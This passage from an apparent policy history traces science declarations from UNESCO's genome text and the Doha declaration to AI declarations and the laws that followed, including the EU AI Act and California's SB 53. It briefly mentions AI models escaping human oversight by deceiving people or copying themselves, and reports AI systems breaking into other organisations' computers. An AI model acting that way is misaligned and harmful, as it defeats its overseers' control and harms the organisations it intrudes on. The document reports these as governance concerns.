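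The 2025 meeting had about 300 participants from 25 countries and a much wider agenda. It produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the NIH could turn the 1975 scientists' promise into a rule, but that a regulator cannot do the same with an entreaty, because it only asks others to act.

The 1974 letter asked the NIH for a committee to draft rules, and the agency set one up four months before Asilomar. The rules went beyond what the scientists had promised. The letter's request succeeded partly because it went to a single agency that paid for most of the affected research. The 2025 entreaties addressed the whole field, its regulators and unnamed "future stakeholders".

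## Genome data, medicines and gene editing, 1997 to 2023

After Asilomar, declarations about the life sciences came from a United Nations agency, two heads of government, a meeting of trade ministers and a series of scientific summits. Only the trade ministers had authority over a binding treaty, and governments have used their declaration to buy cheaper medicines.

### UNESCO and the heritage of humanity

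In November 1997 UNESCO's General Conference unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*. Article 1 calls the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, the basis of the unity of the human family and states that "in a symbolic sense, it is the heritage of humanity."

UNESCO's bioethics committee had drafted stronger wording that called the genome "the common heritage of humanity", a phrase that already had a legal meaning. Ida, a Japanese law professor on the committee, traces the idea in *Human Genome as Common Heritage of Mankind* (2000) to 1967, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, feared that rich countries would divide the ocean floor among themselves. Treaties later applied it to the Moon and the deep seabed. Under them, no state may own the place or its resources, and an international body supervises any exploitation, which must benefit humanity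 as a whole.

Taken literally, this would have disrupted patent law. Ida thought the genome could not be patented at all. In Ida's scheme, an international data bank would register research findings and charge people to apply them, splitting the fee between the researcher and humanity.

In July 1997, government experts removed the word "common" and added "symbolic". Ida, who had tried to keep the original wording, describes a compromise with countries that worried about the collective and financial overtones of "common". Drawing on records of the drafting, Kabata and Thaldar (2023) report in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* that developing countries objected because they feared international companies could take freely from a common resource, while developed countries disliked the communal element. Adding "symbolic" removed the consequences that each side feared.

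The drafters worded other provisions just as carefully. Article 4 forbids financial gain from the genome "in its natural state", so a company could argue that a gene it had isolated in a laboratory was no longer in that state. The preamble leaves patent treaties unaffected, including TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that sets minimum patent rules for its members. *A Map to a New Treasure Island* (Byk, 2000) quotes a draft in which states "shall undertake" to ensure respect for the principles, but in the final text they "should make every effort" to promote them.

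A binding treaty had seemed unrealistic because genome research was so controversial, according to the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *UNESCO's Declaration on the Human Genome*. Yet the Council of Europe had opened one, the Oviedo Convention, for signature in April 1997. It requires states that ratify it to ban financial gain from the human body and its parts, and any medical intervention meant to change the genome of a person's descendants. Several large countries, including Britain and Germany, never ratified it.

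The UN General Assembly endorsed UNESCO's declaration in December 1998, but patent offices continued as before. In July 1998 the European Union had adopted a directive that allowed patents on isolated genes even if their structure was identical to the natural one. In *UNESCO Intellectual Property and the Human Genome*, Kirby describes a UNESCO symposium where a speaker said that the European Patent Office had received thousands of applications and granted hundreds of patents by early 2001. Experts from developed countries defended such patents at the symposium, while participants from developing countries and campaign groups attacked them.

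Even the stronger draft might have changed little. Ossorio (2007), in *The human genome as common heritage*, examined two legal traditions behind the idea and concluded that either would allow gene patents. This conflicts with Ida's reading, and no court has had to choose between the two views. Kabata and Thaldar argue that the declaration still places the genome under the common-heritage framework, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that governments deliberately removed the phrase. The Norwegian committees describe the declaration as an important reference for later documents, but say it needs national legislation before it binds anyone in a particular case.

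### The Clinton-Blair statement

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990. In 1996 its scientists agreed in Bermuda to put their DNA sequences online, and laboratories eventually did so within 24 hours of finishing them. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter set up Celera Genomics, a company that planned to finish the genome years before the public project and sell access to its database.

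On 14 March 2000, the leaders of the two governments that had paid for most of the public project called for "raw fundamental data on the human genome" to be freely available to scientists everywhere. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000), they also supported patents, predicting that intellectual property protection for "gene-based inventions" would help stimulate new health care products. They ended by praising the project's scientists for releasing their data and commending the policy to others.

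The statement did not require companies to do anything, and the policy it praised was four years old, but many investors understood it differently. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) blames an MSNBC report that paraphrased the White House press secretary, Joe Lockhart, as saying that the Patent Office had decided scientists could not patent individual genes. CBS News' *U.S., Britain Discourage Gene Patents* attributes much the same remark to Lockhart and describes the statement as an agreement "aimed at banning the patenting of single genes". The mistake may therefore have started at the press briefing.

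The Nasdaq biotech index fell nearly 13% that day, Seachrist reported in the newsletter BioWorld. By the end of trading, Incyte had lost 27% and Celera 19%, according to Lewis in *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*, though CNNfn (2000) put Celera's loss at 25%. BioCentury estimated that genomics companies lost $10.4 billion in value.

The wider market explains part of this fall. The Nasdaq composite, which covers the whole exchange, fell 4.1% that day, about nine points less than the biotech index. Biotech shares usually swing more than the market. If they normally moved 1.5 times as much, the market's fall would account for about six of the 13 points, leaving seven unexplained. This probably overstates the market's effect, because the biotech slump had helped pull the composite down. One strategist told CNNfn (2000) that the market was doing fine "until the biotechs got slammed".

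The composite had also fallen almost 3% the day before, before anyone had seen the statement, and Seachrist dates the biotech sector's decline to the start of the month, when investors began to worry about higher interest rates. CNNfn reported that, even after the fall, the index was still up about 37% for the year. An analyst quoted by Seachrist thought some holders "may have been looking for an excuse to sell".

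The rest of the fall could have come from the misreport or from the statement itself, though the statement gave investors little reason to sell. The industry's trade association, BIO (2000), pointed out the same day that nobody could patent raw sequence anyway and that the two leaders had endorsed patents on inventions. William Haseltine, the head of Human Genome Sciences, called the statement "really good news". Incyte's chief executive said the company already copied the public data every day and sold what it added to them. Celera had more to lose from free data, but its investors had known about the public project for years.

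If the misreport had been the only cause, prices should have recovered once companies corrected it. The biotech index regained only 3% the next day, leaving it about 10% below its level before the statement. BioCentury's *Genomics stocks continue slump* (2000) reports that genomics shares lost most of their morning gains by the afternoon. On 5 April Clinton reaffirmed his support for gene patents and admitted that he and Blair had "crashed the market there for a day". Celera rose 56% that day to $115, according to Seachrist, and three other genomics companies gained 17% to 20%. Since Clinton announced no new policy, the jump suggests that investors were still unsure about patents three weeks after the first correction.

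But Celera had traded at around $142 on the day of the statement and at less than $74 just before Clinton's reassurance. The statement cannot plausibly explain this further halving, because investors had already read it. The Nasdaq had peaked on 10 March, and technology shares in general were collapsing.

*Concentrated Announcements on Clustered Data* (Bastin and Hübner, 2006) is an event study of the two political announcements and a scientific one by Celera that spring. It found that all three had a major impact on biotech shares, and that shares in medicine developers and technology suppliers reacted differently. This confirms that political news moved prices, but it does not show whether investors were reacting to the statement or to mistaken accounts of it. The misreport most likely caused most of the excess fall on 14 March, since it was the only real bad news that day.

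The statement had some influence on later texts and on the industry. In May 2000 UNESCO's director-general asked the G8, a group of leading industrial powers, to support free access to genome data. The G8 leaders' communiqué that July called for the release of "all raw fundamental data on human DNA sequences as such". This wording is much closer to Clinton and Blair's than to the UNESCO declaration's. People familiar with the industry told the Center for Public Integrity that the fall in share prices helped push genome companies into political activity, so the statement may have strengthened the lobby for gene patents.

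### Gene patents up to *Myriad*

The Patent Office was already revising its rules when Clinton and Blair spoke, and comments on its draft were due eight days later. The final guidelines, issued in January 2001, required applicants to name a specific, substantial and credible use for a gene. This made speculative patents harder to get, but the guidelines confirmed that an isolated gene could be patented. By 2005, patents claimed nearly a fifth of all human genes, according to a count by the researchers Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray.

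Myriad Genetics held some of the most valuable gene patents. It had located two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which certain mutations raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from about 12% to between 50% and 80%. A laboratory has to isolate the genes to test for the mutations, so the patents covered every test. Myriad sent warning letters to a University of Pennsylvania laboratory and sued others until it was the only provider.

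Doctors, patients and advocacy groups challenged the patents in 2009. In a supporting brief, campaign groups led by the International Center for Technology Assessment devoted a section to arguing that genes are "the common heritage of humanity" and that nobody should own them (*Brief for Amici Curiae*). The brief cites authorities ranging from an 1889 ruling on pine needles to the UN declaration on indigenous peoples, but omits the UNESCO genome declaration, the one international text that applies the word "heritage" to the genome.

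In June 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Myriad could not patent the isolated genes. Justice Clarence Thomas relied on an old rule against patenting products of nature. He wrote that Myriad had found an important gene, but that separating it from its surroundings was "not an act of invention". Breaking the chemical bonds at each end of the gene made no difference, because Myriad's claims concerned the information in it. The Court did allow patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory copy that leaves out the parts of a gene that do not code for protein, because it does not normally occur in nature.

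Thomas cited neither the UNESCO declaration nor the Clinton-Blair statement. The ruling looks a little like the distinction Clinton and Blair had drawn between raw data and gene-based inventions, but the Court based it on its own decisions of 1948 and 1980. Thomas did use the administration's position as a reason not to defer to the Patent Office, because government lawyers had argued, against the office's long practice, that isolated DNA was not patentable. Other laboratories began offering BRCA tests within days of the ruling.

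### The Doha Declaration

Patents on medicines caused a sharper conflict than patents on genes. TRIPS requires WTO members to grant medicine patents, but Article 31 lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows someone else to make or import the product without the patent owner's consent, in return for payment to the owner. The applicant normally has to negotiate with the owner first, but a government may skip that step in a national emergency or when it is buying for public use.

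Governments disagreed about how freely they could use this power. When South Africa passed a law in 1997 to obtain cheaper medicines during its AIDS epidemic, 39 drug companies sued, and the United States applied trade pressure. The companies withdrew in April 2001 after an international outcry. That October, after letters containing anthrax killed people in the United States, American officials talked of overriding Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer cut its price. This made it awkward for the United States to object when poorer countries made the same threat.

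WTO ministers met in Doha, Qatar, the next month and adopted a separate declaration on TRIPS and public health. They agreed that the treaty "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health". More usefully, they listed what members could do:

- Each member may grant compulsory licences and has "the freedom to determine the grounds" for them.
- Each member may decide for itself what counts as a national emergency, and epidemics such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria can qualify.
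- The least-developed countries need not grant or enforce medicine patents until 2016, a date that members later moved to 2033.

Article 31 still posed a problem for countries without a drug industry. It requires a compulsory licence to serve mainly the domestic market, and the factories these countries would buy from are abroad. The ministers told the WTO's TRIPS council to find a solution by the end of 2002. Members agreed on a waiver in August 2003 and turned it into a formal amendment in December 2005, the first to the substance of any WTO agreement. The amendment took effect in January 2017, after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. The declaration's path to binding law is unusually easy to trace because the ministers set both the task and the deadline.

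The amendment itself has had little effect. Only Rwanda has completed a purchase under the system, importing about 15.6 million tablets of an AIDS medicine from the Canadian company Apotex in 2008 and 2009. Apotex said it would not repeat the procedure, which requires notices from both countries and a licence for a fixed quantity.

Governments used the rest of the declaration much more, though estimates depend on what researchers count. Reed Beall and Randall Kuhn (2012) verified 24 episodes, in 17 countries between 1995 and mid-2011, in which a government had publicly considered or issued a compulsory licence for a medicine. Most involved AIDS medicines, and activity fell sharply after 2006. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018) also searched procurement records, including letters in which health ministries told suppliers that patents would not block an order. They found 176 possible uses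 of the treaty's flexibilities by 89 countries from 2001 to 2016. Of these, 100 were compulsory or government-use licences and 40 relied on the exemption for the least-developed countries. Governments carried out 152 of the 176. The second count is probably more accurate, since a ministry buying cheap generics has no reason to publicise it.

Some licences led to large price cuts. In 2007 Brazil was paying Merck $1.59 a day per patient for the AIDS medicine efavirenz. It rejected an offer of 30% off, issued a licence and imported a generic at about $0.45 a day. In 2012 India licensed the company Natco to make Bayer's cancer medicine sorafenib for 8,880 rupees a month, when Bayer's price was about 280,000.

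These are the best-known cases, so they are weak evidence about the average. Beall, Kuhn and the lawyer Amir Attaran (2015) compared the prices countries obtained through compulsory licences for AIDS medicines with the prices international buyers paid for the same products. In 19 of 30 comparisons the licence price was higher, often by more than a quarter. Many of the licences relied on local factories with small production runs. International buyers benefited from larger volumes, but they depended on generic makers whose customers could lawfully ignore patents, so the comparison does not show that Doha was irrelevant.

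Doha was only one reason prices fell. In February 2001, nine months before the ministers met, the Indian company Cipla offered a year's AIDS treatment for $350, while Western brands cost more than $10,000. Large donor funds then created a market for such products. Countries could also face consequences for using the declaration. After Thailand licensed one of Abbott's AIDS medicines in 2007, the company withdrew its applications to sell new products there, and the United States put the country on a trade watch list.

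The Doha declaration was still more useful than the genome texts, because the power to license already existed in a binding treaty and in most national patent laws. A health minister who wanted cheaper medicine could issue a licence under national law without cooperation from abroad, and needed only an answer to the charge that the licence broke TRIPS. The declaration supplied that answer, with the agreement of the governments that might otherwise have complained. In 2018 a WTO panel in a dispute over Australia's plain cigarette packets treated part of the declaration as an agreement between members on how to interpret TRIPS. The WTO's appeal judges accepted the panel's use of it in 2020, without settling its formal legal status. The UNESCO declaration had no treaty to interpret, and it expressly left the patent agreements alone.

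### Covid-19 vaccines as a public good

In May 2020 Xi Jinping told the World Health Assembly that any Chinese Covid-19 vaccine would become a global public good, and other heads of government used the phrase too. The assembly's resolution was more cautious, applying the term to "extensive immunization" rather than to vaccines. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others. Reduced transmission fits that definition, but a dose of vaccine does not, and there were too few doses in 2021. The United States dissociated itself from the resolution's paragraphs on flexibility over patents.

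The phrase did not specify how many doses governments or companies should share, at what price or by when. COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought early and in bulk, and India, the scheme's main supplier, restricted exports during its own epidemic.

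India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that the WTO suspend patents and other protections for Covid products. After 20 months, members agreed to a much narrower five-year measure that let developing countries license vaccine patents for export with fewer formalities. By then vaccine supply exceeded demand, and no government is known to have used the measure.

The compulsory licences that Doha affirmed also suited vaccines less well than pills. A competent chemist can usually work out how to copy a tablet, but a vaccine maker needs cell lines or production methods that a patent may not disclose. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, so a compulsory licence would have added little to the permission that the South African company Afrigen already had. Afrigen still had to develop its own version of Moderna's vaccine because Moderna would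 not share its methods.

### The gene-editing summits

Scientists had meanwhile returned to the approach of Asilomar. CRISPR, a technique developed in 2012, made it cheap to cut and change DNA at a chosen point. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their own children. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing, chaired the organising committee.

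The summit's organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" on the use in question. They did not say who would decide whether that consensus existed. Two weeks later the U.S. Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of this kind. A House committee had already approved a version of the ban in June, so the summit did not cause it.

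In November 2018, days before the second international summit on human genome editing, held in Hong Kong, reporters revealed that the biophysicist He Jiankui had already edited human embryos and used them to start pregnancies. His team at a university in Shenzhen had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born that autumn and a third child later. The medical case was weak because clinics can already prevent a father from infecting a child by washing the sperm. He Jiankui had heard the scientific objections and went ahead in secret. The summit's organisers called the work irresponsible, but in the same statement they said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards proper trials. Critics took this as a step back from the earlier demand for consensus.

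In 1976 a laboratory that ignored the gene-splicing rules could lose its grant. That threat would have had little force against He Jiankui, who Chinese investigators said had raised his own money and evaded supervision. China's health ministry had banned pregnancies from gene-edited embryos in 2003, but the rules carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

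China's legislature added criminal penalties a year later. Under an amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect in March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal faces up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. The scandal caused this change much more clearly than any summit did. Lawmakers had left the 2003 rules without criminal penalties for three years after the Washington statement, and they acted after children had been born.

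The summits might have deterred scientists from trying the same thing, but nobody can count experiments that did not happen. The summits gave governments no new power, but any state could already outlaw a medical procedure in its own territory. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted it. Many of these bans were older than CRISPR.

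At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". A scientist who did it anyway would now risk prison in Shenzhen, but in a country with no ban the main penalty would be the disapproval of other scientists, as it had been in 2015.

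## AI declarations from 2019 to 2024 and what entered law

Courts could not enforce the AI declarations of 2019 to 2024, just as the gene-editing summits could only ask scientists to hold back. But legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany were drafting AI laws in the same years, and some phrases in the laws that followed match the declarations almost exactly. In other places, the declarations and the laws probably both drew on what companies were already doing.

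### From the OECD to Seoul

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, on 22 May 2019. Its five principles concern shared prosperity, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety, and accountability. Five further recommendations ask governments to fund research, train workers and cooperate with one another. The text is not binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 adhering governments in July 2021. The recommendation's definition of "AI system" later had more legal effect than its principles.

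In July 2023, seven American companies accepted eight commitments at the White House's request. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to search their models for dangerous weaknesses before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish each major model's abilities and limits. The other two commitments concerned research on harms such as bias and using AI on problems such as climate change.

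Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt from them. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

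The 28 countries that met at Bletchley Park that November included the United States and China. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they and the European Union expressed particular concern about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and its possible use in cyberattacks and biotechnology. They said that companies building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments' own commitments were vaguer. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and make policies suited to their national circumstances, bearing in mind the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach.

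Governments and companies made more specific statements at the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the governments' texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China signed neither. The ministers described abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or escaping human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies on thresholds for such risks and have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

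Sixteen companies also accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven White House signatories as well as xAI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policies. Each company promised to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
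- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the French summit, which took place in February 2025

Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

### The OECD definition in the EU AI Act

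The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, defining AI as software developed with any of the techniques listed in an annex. In March 2023, negotiators in the European Parliament agreed to replace this definition with wording close to the OECD's. The law firm Akin Gump's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023) quotes the new wording. The OECD then revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, a month before EU negotiators settled the main terms of the Act.

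| Element | OECD, 2019 | Parliament negotiators, March 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How it works | Not stated | Not stated | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
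| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Adds content |
| Environments affected | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | "Designed to operate with varying levels" | "Designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | "Designed to operate with varying levels" |
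| Change after release | Not stated | Not stated | Varying adaptiveness | May be adaptive |

The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions of an AI system. The EU took "machine-based system" from the OECD, and probably the language on inference and adaptiveness too. But "explicit or implicit" and "physical" were in the Parliament's text eight months before the OECD adopted them, and the Commission's 2021 draft already listed "content" among a system's outputs. The OECD explained that replacing "real" with "physical" brought its text into line with "other international processes", and it presented the whole revision as a chance to align with rule-making in the EU and Japan. The dates do not prove who thought of each phrase first, because many governments belong to both bodies and may have seen each other's drafts.

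The final Act also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels", which OECD officials had just removed from their own text because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

The EU AI Act's recitals, which serve as its preamble, contain the best direct evidence of influence. In Recital 12, legislators wrote that the definition of an AI system should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI".

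*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the definitions in them derive from the OECD's. It also found that the OECD's experts adapted their scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook could explain why different drafters had similar ideas, but not why they used the same phrases in the same order.

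The definition of an AI system determines which products the Act covers. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), the definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring. The bans apply only to products that meet the definition, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The definition was still in force in late 2026.

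Borrowing the definition can also leave a company unsure of its duties under the Act. The OECD stated in 2024 that its definition deliberately left questions of liability to others. The Act gives different duties to companies that supply AI models and companies that supply AI systems, so regulators need to distinguish the two. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment in 2019, but by 2024 as almost any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD's texts give little help to a company that adds a content filter or a search tool to someone else's model and needs to know whether it has changed the model or only built a system around it.

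### The list of dangers in recital 110

In recital 110 of the Act, EU legislators listed dangers from powerful general-purpose models that "international approaches" had identified. They did not name those approaches, but several phrases in the recital come from the 2023 declarations.

| Danger | Earlier text | EU AI Act, recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (Bletchley) | Same words |
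| Cyberattacks | "Vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" (White House) | Same words |
| Use of tools | "The capacity to control physical systems" (White House) | Same words, with interference in critical infrastructure added |
| Copying | Capacity to "make copies of themselves" (White House) | Risk of "making copies of themselves", with training other models added |

The American phrases probably reached Brussels through the G7, a group of large economies whose meetings the EU attends. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers that reworked the White House list and already contained both additions. Phrases from that list, which seven American companies had accepted in July 2023, were in a European statute within a year.

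The recital has an indirect legal effect: it helps regulators decide which dangers count as "systemic risk." Article 55 of the Act requires companies whose models pose such risk to assess and reduce it. That duty had other origins, as the European Parliament had voted in June 2023, before either declaration, to make developers of large general-purpose models identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

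### Thresholds and published frameworks

The Seoul commitments came too late to influence the text of the EU's AI Act, which member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. They could still influence the code of practice, which the Act left to be written later. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

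California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers many of the same subjects. Both the EU and California use the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model as a rough measure of its power.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that accepted them | Signatories with systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
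| Thresholds | Company sets levels of intolerable risk | Company sets and justifies tiers of risk | Company describes its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities |
| Safety framework | Publish it | Give it to the Commission; publish a summary if needed to limit risk | Publish it, with limited deletions |
| If risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed | No general ban, but the company must follow its own framework |
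| Penalty | None | None for breaking the code itself; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Article 56 of the Act is good evidence that the EU code drew on international texts, because it required officials to oversee the drafting while "taking into account international approaches". Some of the drafters had also worked closely with the summits. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired one of the code's working groups while leading the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The second edition of that report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake, who also helped to lead the code's drafting, among its advisers.

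The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can publish less than the Seoul commitments called for, because they give the Commission their full safety framework but may publish only a summary. Meta accepted the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the code.

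The evidence that the Seoul summit influenced California is weaker. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature said that major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. It credited an expert working group that Newsom had convened and did not mention the summit. California legislators had also begun working on the idea before Seoul. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols for the largest models. Newsom vetoed it that September, and Wiener then sponsored SB 53, which dropped most of the stricter duties.

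The companies' own policies explain much of the similarity between the Seoul commitments, the EU's rules and California's law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the testing organisation METR, compares three frameworks that predated the commitments, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies planned to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to tighten security as a model approached a threshold. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did.

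Ministers told the UK Parliament that the British government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies in the months before the Bletchley summit, so the companies had not acted entirely on their own. The Seoul summit then extended the practice to companies that had no such framework and set a deadline. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. That made it easier for California to present its law as standardizing normal practice, which is probably the most that Seoul contributed to the law.

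SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes voluntary promises enforceable by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. A company that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model can therefore break the law by releasing it. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The ban was close to the Seoul promise not to deploy, though the California bill that Newsom vetoed contained a similar one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and replaced much of the text with California's. Hochul described the result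 as building on California's framework, so any influence from Seoul on the final version came mostly through California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

A computing threshold from a revoked federal order is also now in state law. When the White House announced the company commitments, it promised an executive order, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. President Biden signed the order in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield (2024) found in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this figure had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure eight months later.

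### Safety institutes and the scientific report

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models, and the United States announced one the same week. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023, so the declaration did not create it, but the summit gave it a role in testing companies' models. At the summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU met with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and recognised the importance of working together on safety tests (UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023)).

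The institutes could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had promised Britain early access had not yet given it. The EU's AI Office, which works alongside the institutes, has statutory authority. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it without the company's consent.

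At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU declared that they aimed to connect these bodies in an international network. In September 2024, Belfield listed all ten countries and the AI Office as members. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined but Germany and Italy were not members. Both leading institutes changed their names in 2025, Britain's to the AI Security Institute and America's to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

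The scientific report is easier to credit to Bletchley because the governments there asked for a specific product, as the trade ministers had at Doha, and Britain supplied the staff to produce it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers controlled the content and made no policy recommendations.

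### Did the declarations prepare the law or delay it?

The strongest evidence that the declarations prepared the way for the law is its wording. EU legislators copied phrases from the declarations and said in the recitals that they were following international work. The evidence that the declarations only tracked the law is mostly the timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the White House commitments, and the California legislature was already considering SB 1047 when the companies signed at Seoul. Both accounts fit the record if the declarations influenced how legislators described AI and its dangers, but not whether they legislated.

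Britain is the main evidence for delay. It hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul summit. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) noted that the government elected in July 2024 had promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not yet done so. Britain still had no dedicated AI law in December 2026, when Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

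Ritchie and colleagues trace Britain's preference for light regulation through existing agencies back to at least 2018, before the summits. The declarations may have made that preference easier to defend, since ministers could point to them as action. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, passed a general AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026.

Signing a declaration did not reliably predict whether a government would legislate. Of the governments that signed at Seoul, the EU and South Korea have laws on frontier models, while Britain and the United States have no national law on them. California and New York did not take part in the summits, yet both passed one. When the Biden administration announced the company commitments in 2023, it promised to seek bipartisan legislation. By late 2026, Congress had passed no such law, and the federal regulations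 that were supposed to replace the commitments had not been issued.

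## AI declarations in 2025 and 2026

After Seoul, more governments endorsed AI declarations, but the texts set lower expectations for governments and companies. The declarations included safety again only in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

### From Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi

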